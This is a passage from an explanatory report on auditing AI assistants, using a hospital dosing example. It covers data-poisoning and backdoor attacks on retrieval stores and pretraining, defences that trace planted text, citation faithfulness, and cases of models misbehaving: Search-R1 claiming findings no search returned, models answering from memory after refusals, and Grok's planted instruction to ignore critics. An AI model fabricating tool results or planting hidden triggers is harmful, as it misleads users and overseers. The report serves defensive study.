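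Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, the unexplained 2% is a large gap for an audit. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two directions each, so more than 60,000 directions would be unexplained. An auditor who knew what each neuron does still wouldn't know what millions of them will do together in response to a new prompt. A readable network can help an auditor explain a behaviour and find others like it, but the auditor can't yet use it to certify that no harmful behaviour exists.

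Auditors may nevertheless have to rely on these tools more. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic expects to catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

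### Whether anyone has planted something

Attackers can add false or harmful text to a document store or to a model's training data. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text each takes:

| | Document store | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
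| Planted documents | 5 per question | 250 in total |
| Size of the collection | 2.68 million texts | Up to 260 billion tokens |
| Planted share | 0.00019% of texts | 0.00016% of tokens |
| Effect | The attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions | Gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears |

The shares are almost the same, but they don't indicate the same risk. An attack on the store depends on whether the planted texts rank among the few passages that reach the model, so millions of clean documents on other subjects offer no protection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that one planted text per question could be enough.

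Souly and colleagues found that the success of an attack during pretraining depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and 250 documents were enough to make all of them write gibberish, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Gibberish does limited harm, but the number of examples also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

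Planting an answer to one question is easier in a store that takes in public text than in pretraining data, because it needs fewer documents and works as soon as the software indexes them. Someone attacking pretraining has to get documents past the developer's filters and wait for a new model, and the effect has to survive that model's later training. If it does, it affects every product built on the model. Access can matter more than the number of documents needed. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect, but only the hospital's staff can add documents to its store, so an attacker would need an insider or a stolen password.

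Planted text is also easier to trace in a store than in weights. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first system for tracing it. After a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics retrieves the passages most relevant to the question and has a language model judge whether each one led to the error. It removes the passages judged responsible and repeats the search until the top results all look harmless.

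Some attacks can fool that judge. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on four attacks meant to make an assistant refuse to answer. On two of the paper's datasets, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts. The paper's own system, RAGOrigin, measures each text's effect instead of relying on a judge. It sorts the store by similarity to the question and gives the model the first five texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops once half of the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. If the first group produces the wrong answer and the second doesn't, it examines only those ten texts.

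RAGOrigin then scores each text on its similarity to the question, on how well it helps a small model predict the question, and on how likely it makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and divides the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups. In tests on five datasets, RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts it examined and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with 69% to 100% before.

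Both systems work only after someone notices a wrong answer, and a doctor might not notice a wrong but plausible dose. The operator must also establish that the store caused the error, because RAGOrigin always finds a higher-scoring group, even when the error came from the weights. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a system that looks for planted answers without needing a report of a wrong answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) starts from the log of a bad answer and tries to find the exact characters responsible, which would let an operator correct a page without deleting it.

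An auditor who knows the trigger phrase and has the full training corpus would find all 250 documents in seconds with an exact search. If the auditor doesn't know the phrase, they have nothing to search for, and the model behaves normally in every test that doesn't include it.

Planted text is hardest to undo once a model has learned from it. Deleting the 250 documents protects only models trained afterwards. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but slowly and by unpredictable amounts. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to each model's internal state. No single vector worked across a whole family of models without damaging them. Vectors made from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know its trigger.

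### What a clean corpus certifies

Even a perfect audit of the training data would not show that the weights are safe, because attackers can change the weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. The edit involved no documents, so searching the corpus could not have found it. Their detectors caught 91.4% of the edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but they also flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If 10 out of 10,000 downloaded models had been edited this way, the detectors would flag about nine of them, along with some 970 clean models.

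Ordinary training also gives models abilities and facts that no document contains. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that when researchers removed every example of an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from the training data, models still learned to handle it from related constructions. Another group found that models could state some facts linking two things that no training passage mentioned together. The group attributed this partly to good guesses and partly to what the models had learned from related facts.

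At the hospital, an auditor who has read every document, rebuilt the index and accounted for each change can certify that nothing in the store gives 40 mg as the maximum dose. But the assistant that reads the store could still give 40 mg from its weights, so the auditor also has to test the whole assistant to find out what it will tell doctors.

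## Whether a cited source produced the answer

Most doctors will never read an audit of the assistant, so when it tells them the maximum dose is 20 mg, the evidence they can see is the citation beside it. The citation shows where the answer came from only if the source exists and supports the claim, and the model used it. A doctor who opens the source can check that it exists and supports the claim, but not whether the model used it.

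Citations can also make people trust an answer before they check anything. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the citations were picked at random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

### Whether the source exists

A model without search has to write a web address from memory, and often gets it wrong. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models for sources in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* Only 41% to 69% of the links from the four models without web search led to a working page, compared with 99% for GPT-4 with search.

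AI tools with search can still misidentify sources. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search for any of the excerpts found the original among the first three results, but CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. In 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use these tools to identify excerpts, so the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

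Invented sources have since become rare. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports that five of seven research agents, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented no papers. However, the most accurate of them, Opus 4.8, averaged only 39.9% when extracting measurements from the literature, so a claim can still be wrong when its source is real.

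### Whether the source supports the claim

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N},$$

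where $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that support only part of a statement, provided that the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a doctor this three-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Cited document | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum dose is 20 mg a day. | New guideline | Full |
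| | Storage leaflet | None |
| The drug can cause dizziness and interacts with warfarin. | Side-effects page | Dizziness only |
| | Interactions page | Warfarin only |
| Most patients tolerate it well. | None | None |

The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the four citations count towards precision (the guideline and the two pages that together cover the second sentence), so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Dropping the leaflet would raise precision to 100% without changing recall. Citing every document in the store for every sentence would raise recall but greatly reduce precision.

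In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge the answers of four search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, to 1,450 queries. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected that some engines copied closely from web pages, which kept the citations accurate but brought in irrelevant text.

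Medical answers did little better. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions using SourceCheckup. This system splits each answer into statements, downloads the cited pages, and has a language model compare every statement with every page. A statement passes if any page cited in the answer supports it, which is a more lenient test than Liu and colleagues' recall. Even so, about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search failed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one failed statement.

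Those failures were probably concentrated in certain answers. In the 2024 version of the research, GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per answer, and 69% of the statements passed. If the failures had been spread randomly across answers, only about 10% of answers would have passed completely, but 54% did. One reason is that GPT-4 gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers. The type of question also mattered, with close to 80% of answers passing completely when the questions came from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% when they came from patients' posts on Reddit.

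Estimates of how well sources support Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, depend heavily on the method. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers medical overviews and reports that the cited text supported only 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that could be checked. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the supported share to 33%.

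Medical questions may be harder to answer from sources, but the studies also used different standards. The general study accepted claims that a reader could infer from a cited page. Both studies used models as judges, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts in the general one. Model judges can do much worse on difficult cases. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports a test in which most claims lacked support. Eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 at identifying the supported ones, where 1 is perfect.

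Amani and colleagues also checked claims against pages that the assistants had retrieved but not cited. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14% to 53% of claims. Roughly 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the researchers checked, and these were the least accurate. If the hospital's assistant took a dose from an uncited handbook, a pharmacist who followed the citation would correct the wrong page.

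Research agents, which write long reports from many searches, can make mistakes at more stages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In some systems, one agent reads the sources and another writes the report from its notes. If the notes misstate a source, the report can match the notes and still be wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that samples sentences from each agent's work to find where mistakes enter.

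### Whether the model used the source

None of these figures measures whether a cited source produced the answer. Liu told Stanford HAI that it wasn't clear how often the search engines relied on retrieved text and how often they generated content from the model itself.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also helped produce the claim. A model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A reader who opens the passage finds the claim there and has no reason to suspect that the model didn't use it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in law, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

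Post-rationalization does no immediate harm while the page and the model's memory agree. But if the pharmacist changes the page, an answer that came from memory may stay the same. So a correct citation doesn't prove that the document store controls the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it five passages with each question, then noted a short phrase in its answer and the passage it cited for that phrase. They then added the phrase to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added words, such as "Emperor penguin", were too few to prove anything, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage.

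When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the researchers had chosen the passage at random, 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that the original test lacked. They counted how often a model would cite the same passage without the added phrase. When the answer already cited the passage for something else, the model always cited it without the phrase, because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited. In their own test, such passages kept a citation somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases after the phrase was added. Without the control, that would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues' 55% may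 be misleading for the same reason.

The test is sounder for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. Khan and Bhuyan ran it on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

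Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. Their training rewarded correct final answers, so a wrong citation did not lower their reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows a planted phrase, but they haven't tried this.

These experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. They don't show that the answers came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and erred only when it added the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

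### Removing or changing the passage

A more direct test of use is to change the cited passage, generate the answer again and compare. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that removes a source and records whether the answer or its citations change. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test that alters the sources instead. For example, if the assistant answers 20 mg, software replaces that value with a false one, such as 25 mg, in every retrieved passage and title, then reruns the question. A new answer of 25 mg counts as coming from the context, and 20 mg as coming from memory. The test discards cases where the new answer gives both values or neither, and excludes questions that contain the original value, since the model could copy it from there.

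Removing one passage at a time can mislead when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the guideline and a pharmacy bulletin both give 20 mg. If an auditor removes either one, the model still answers 20 mg from the other. Neither passage seems to matter, yet removing both might change the answer back to 40 mg. The auditor can remove passages in groups, but five passages make 31 possible groups. Changing every passage at once avoids the problem, but the auditor can't tell which passage the model used.

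The model's memory can also hide the fact that it used a passage. Wallat and colleagues point out that when someone alters a passage the model relied on, the model may draw on other evidence or its memory instead. If the new dose is also in its memory, the model will answer 20 mg even after the auditor removes every passage, whether or not it used them the first time.

Altering the value has a different weakness, because it creates a context-memory conflict that the original request didn't have. If the passages now give 25 mg and the assistant still answers 20 mg, it relies on its memory when the two disagree, but it may still have read the original answer from the guideline when they agreed. An answer of 25 mg shows only that the passages can override the model's memory, not that they produced the original answer. Details in the passages that still fit the old value can also affect the result.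 Many systems choose words partly at random, so an auditor should first repeat the original request several times to see how much the answer varies when the passages stay the same.

These problems are most serious for someone investigating how the assistant produced a particular answer last week. The pharmacist mainly wants to know whether the next edit will take effect, and can test this by changing the page and asking the question again in several wordings.

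### Quotations and logs

Some systems avoid having to determine whether the model used a source by having software copy the source's words into the answer. Co-LMLM's lookups work this way, which proves where the copied words came from. But the model writes the rest of the sentence, so it could attach a correctly copied "20 mg" to the wrong group of patients. Any fact it doesn't look up still comes from its weights.

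A stricter design limits the whole answer to quotations. Software searches the cited document for each quotation and rejects any that doesn't match exactly. The model could still get the dose from its weights and then find a sentence that agrees with it, so the quotation doesn't prove that the document produced the answer. That matters less here, because the assistant can't answer 40 mg unless some document in the store contains that figure. If the pharmacist deletes every such document, the old dose can't appear in an answer, even if it remains in the weights.

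The design has drawbacks, though. The model still chooses what to quote, and it might leave out the next sentence, which halves the dose for patients with kidney disease. Wu and colleagues note that a system could score perfectly on their test just by quoting known sources word for word, so they recommend measuring the quality of answers as well. Quoting alone also can't combine a guideline with a patient's test results.

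*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions that the citations on the screen aren't a full record of what the assistant retrieved. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, and Grok cited 1.8%. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* lists what an organisation should log for each answer: the original request and any rewritten query, the version of the store, the retrieved documents and their ranking, the exact passages the model received, and the model's version and settings.

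A log of this kind can rule a passage out as the source of an answer, but it can't show that the model used a passage. If the log contains everything in the model's context and the old ward handbook isn't there, the handbook didn't supply the 40 mg for that request. An auditor can also use the log to rerun the request with one passage changed, which is much harder with only the finished answer and its links.

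## What models do when retrieval is withheld or filtered

An operator may also withhold passages from a model on purpose. Suppose the drug's manufacturer reports a safety problem, and the pharmacist withdraws the dosing page until the hospital agrees on a new limit. In the meantime, the assistant shouldn't give any dose. But the old figure of 40 mg is still in its weights, and whether the assistant gives it depends partly on what it receives in place of the page.

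| Condition | What the assistant receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval off | Only the question | Decline, or make clear that the answer comes from memory |
| Empty result | A list with no passages | Report that the search found nothing |
| Answer removed | The guideline without its dosing line | Point out that the dose is missing |
| Silent filter | The next best passages, as if the search had worked normally | Notice that they don't answer the question |
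| Explicit refusal | A message that the search tool can't supply the information | Pass the message on and not work around it |

The assistant should decline to give the withdrawn dose in all five cases. For less risky questions, answering from memory may be acceptable if the assistant says it is doing so.

### Answers with retrieval off

Google's FACTS tests give a rough idea of how much models can answer from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave 15 models one set of factual questions without any tools and another set with web search. These are the results for five of them:

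| Model | Correct from memory | Declined, from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 1% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 13% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 14% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 68% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 14% | 67% |

The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure what search adds. The researchers kept only memory questions that five open-weight models had all got wrong, and only search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer without searching.

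SimpleQA Verified allows a fairer comparison because models can take the same 1,000 questions with and without tools. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report in *SimpleQA Verified* that models with tools answer nearly all of them correctly. From memory alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% correctly and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). If tools bring both models close to 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lose nearly half of its correct answers without them, while Gemini 3 Pro would lose little more than a quarter, even though the questions were chosen to be hard.

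Models also differ in what they do when they lack an answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast showed similarly little knowledge in the FACTS test, but GPT-5 mini declined most of the questions, while Grok 4 Fast answered about 70% of them incorrectly. If its store were switched off, the hospital would much prefer a model that declines.

Users can easily undo this caution, though. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that in the research organisation's own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch AI then added a few sentences telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. A doctor in a hurry might well write something similar. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

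### Passages that lack the answer

A model that would decline to answer without any passages may answer when given some, even if they don't help. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. The guideline's page on side effects is relevant to a question about the maximum dose but isn't sufficient. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether passages were sufficient for the questions they accompanied, and it matched human judgements in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

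The models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from declining 84% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Google's open-weight Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The questions with insufficient passages were probably harder than average, which would explain some of the increase but hardly all of it.

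The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these answers came from memory and some were lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the answer and the model worked out the rest. So removing the dosing line may not be enough. If the page still recommends 10 mg, half the usual maximum, for patients with kidney disease, the assistant can calculate the usual maximum.

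Joren and colleagues tried to reduce the wrong answers with a small separate model that controls whether each answer is released, based on whether the context is sufficient and how confident the main model is in its answer. The share of released answers that were correct rose by between 2% and 10%. The operator can set the threshold for release, so a hospital could release fewer answers in return for greater accuracy. Training the models to answer "I don't know" was less reliable, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

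Clearly marking missing information seems to help with other tools too. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found no dishonest answers when a tool reported an error, but a rate of up to 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise attributes the most harmful failures to plausible fragments that agents don't question.

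Search doesn't necessarily make models more cautious. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions that have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out essential details or ask for something nobody knows. Ten recent models responded to them with and without a search tool. Search overturned between 20% and 67% of the models' correct refusals, and turned only 4% to 17% of their other responses into correct refusals.

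Some of the lost refusals became non-answers instead of false answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave false answers about as often with search as without, at 47%, but in 23% of cases it used up its eight permitted searches without answering. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and it answered 73% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back from the other, which differs in a single detail. A model that refuses everything therefore can't get full marks, as it would if every question were unanswerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, but got both tasks right in only 59.5% of pairs.

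### Silent filters and explicit refusals

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) directly compared silent filters, empty results and refusals. An ordinary search tool returns its closest matches even when nothing in the index answers the question, so a failed search looks just like a successful one. The researchers wanted to know what models would do if the tool refused instead.

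The researchers used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and 557 questions, 300 of which required linking two articles. Each model was asked every question twice, once with the full index and once with the answer deleted. To delete an answer, software removed every passage of the articles that held it, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained it. The search tool then returned the next best matches instead, without indicating that anything had been removed. The researchers checked all 266,969 passages that models received after deletions and found the answer in none of them, so any correct answer after a deletion must have come from memory or a guess.

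The models could search up to eight times, and their instructions allowed them to answer "unknown". In further runs with the answer deleted, the tool returned one of these responses instead of its ordinary results:

- an empty list
- a bare code meaning "no result"
- the code with an explanation that the search had found nothing reliable and the index might lack the information
- the code and explanation, plus a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown"
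- the ordinary passages, with a warning that they might be irrelevant.

They also tried the silent filter with an instruction added to the prompt to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer. The table shows how often models answered "unknown" or an equivalent, averaged over the two kinds of question.

| Model | Silent filter | Silent filter and prompt instruction | Refusal with explanation | Refusal suggesting "unknown" |
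|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

With the silent filter, every model gave many wrong answers. About 65% of these repeated words from an irrelevant passage that the tool returned. This makes silent filtering especially risky for the withdrawn dosing page, because the assistant could copy a figure from another drug's page.

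The two Qwen models and Haiku responded well to refusals. With the explanation, their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. The wording of the refusal mattered, mostly for Haiku. On average, the three models answered "unknown" about 79% of the time with either the empty list or the bare code, 84% with the explanation, and 92.5% with the added suggestion. The warning above ordinary passages hardly helped, since the models answered "unknown" 29% of the time with it and 24% with the silent filter. Models evidently use whatever passages they can see, even with a warning attached.

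Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory after a refusal. On average they were right 39% of the time and wrong 43%, although the scoring counted some correct answers as wrong because of their wording. The refusal didn't forbid them to use memory, so this wasn't exactly disobedience. The prompt instruction did forbid unsupported answers, and Chandradevan and colleagues describe the two models as obeying it. But Opus answered "unknown" only about a fifth of the time and Sonnet about a seventh, far too rarely for an operator to rely on.

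Search-R1 is a small open-weight model trained to search by rewarding correct answers, so it was never rewarded for saying it didn't know. When its searches were refused, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes was Polonius. This is correct, but it came from the model's memory of *Hamlet*.

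In these runs, the researchers knew which answers they had deleted, but an ordinary search tool has to estimate whether its results contain an answer. Of the detectors the researchers tried, the one that caught the most missing answers refused at least once on 61% of one set of unanswerable questions and 71% of the other. It also refused on about a third of the answerable questions.

The pharmacist has an easier task, because the hospital knows which page is missing. Software could keep a hidden placeholder for the page and refuse whenever the placeholder ranks among the top results. One experiment used a similar tool, which refused only when the deletion had changed a search's top results. Qwen3-8B then answered "unknown" 75% of the time, and Haiku 47%. A placeholder wouldn't suit Anna Weber's newsletter, because the placeholder's vector could reveal the text.

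### Models that act as their own search engine

Training methods from 2025 show how well a model's memory can replace a search engine. Teaching a model to search takes many queries, and commercial search engines charge for them. In *ZeroSearch*, researchers at Alibaba had a second language model write the search results instead. They first fine-tuned this second model to produce useful or useless documents on request. As training went on, they made the useless ones more common to teach the first model to handle poor results.

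Training with a simulated search engine worked about as well as training with a real one when the simulator had 7 billion weights, and better when it had 14 billion. The simulator didn't draw only on knowledge in its weights, because its prompt included the correct answer to the question. After training, the searching model used a real search engine.

Self-search reinforcement learning, from a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University, uses no second model. The model writes a query, writes the search result itself, and reasons from that result to an answer. Training rewards it for correct answers in the right format. This process adds no outside information, so any improvement must come from making better use of what the weights already contain. The trained model can also accept real search results in place of its own without further training.

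Text formatted as a search result may therefore come from the model's own memory. Search-R1 invented findings even though its developers had trained it with a real search tool. An auditor checking whether the hospital's assistant consulted the store should use the search software's log rather than the model's account.

### Switching off the store as a control

Switching off a store reliably withholds information the model never learned, such as Monday's guideline, unpublished trial protocols and recent patients' records. It does much less to withhold information common in the training data. It can also undo updates, since the assistant may go back to 40 mg if the hospital switches off retrieval during a fault.

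The hospital can avoid this by having the software send the doctor a fixed message, without passing the question to the model, whenever a search returns no approved page on the drug. This works equally well for a model that ignores instructions to refuse. The assistant will fail to answer some questions it could have answered correctly from memory, which is probably acceptable for doses but not for every request.

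Such a rule still depends on correctly judging whether a page answers the question. A check as accurate as the one in *Sufficient Context* would misjudge about 70 of every 1,000 requests if they were as difficult as the paper's test cases. Before relying on the rule, the hospital should ask the system about the withdrawn dose under all five conditions, in several wordings, including some that invite a guess.

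### Who decides what readers see

Whoever controls a filter controls what readers can learn, and may use it for their own benefit. In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on Musk's social network, X. Grok's visible reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real, and said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it.

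Someone at xAI had used one sentence to instruct a chatbot to disregard certain critics for all its users, without any retraining. Being able to change a system easily through its sources helps the pharmacist protect patients, but it also helped this person shield xAI's owner from criticism.

Users discovered the instruction because it was in Grok's context and Grok repeated it. If the employee had removed the critical sources from the search index instead, Grok would have had no instruction to repeat. It would have received the remaining sources as ordinary results and probably answered from them, as models did in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiments. Asking a chatbot whether someone has filtered its sources is therefore a poor test. An outside auditor needs the list of blocked sources and a way to run the same search with the filter on and off.

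A notice that results were filtered lets readers know to look elsewhere, but it can also reveal that a record exists. If a search for Anna Weber returned "results withheld", anyone could infer that the hospital had a record of her. Google faced this problem after the EU's highest court ruled in 2014 that people had the right to have some search results about them removed. It responded by showing a notice that results might be missing on searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything. The hospital could similarly give the same reply when a record doesn't exist and when the user isn't allowed to see it.

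The model can ignore a refusal and answer from memory, so the reader may never learn of the refusal. The hospital's software should therefore display the notice itself, beside the assistant's answer. For the withdrawn dosing page, the notice can state that the pharmacy has withdrawn the guideline and that doctors should call the pharmacist before prescribing.

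## Keeping hazardous knowledge in a restricted store

Blocking a search doesn't stop the model from giving a dose it already has in its weights. In a stricter arrangement, the developer leaves certain knowledge out of the training data and puts it in a store that only some users can reach. Researchers have suggested this for dual-use knowledge, which helps with legitimate work but could also help someone cause serious harm. Suppose the hospital has a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. Only its virologists need an assistant that can discuss their field in detail.

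In a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies could let their models "access dual-use knowledge databases only when interacting with trusted users". They tested whether a model can be kept ignorant of a subject and whether it can still use the missing knowledge when given a passage that contains it, but they didn't build a restricted database.

### Training a model without the knowledge

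O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of a training corpus. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then used software to flag every document in the corpus that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version of the filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

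The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a bioweapons developer would need to know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on another version of the test, in which they never saw the options side by side. Filtering didn't lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

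Filtering also held up longer when the researchers trained the models further on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added to finished models, usually fail within several hundred training steps, whereas the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens.

These models were weak by current standards, and the test measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to do laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues also expect filtering to work only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Filtering has done poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language.

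### Filtering single tokens

A mostly harmless document can contain one hazardous paragraph, and a filter that removes whole documents must either discard the harmless text too or let the paragraph through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could still read those tokens but the loss ignored them, much as an LMLM's loss ignores looked-up values. In the other, software also replaced them with a placeholder.

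Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with ordinary models trained with less computing. At 1.8 billion weights, an ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other subjects.

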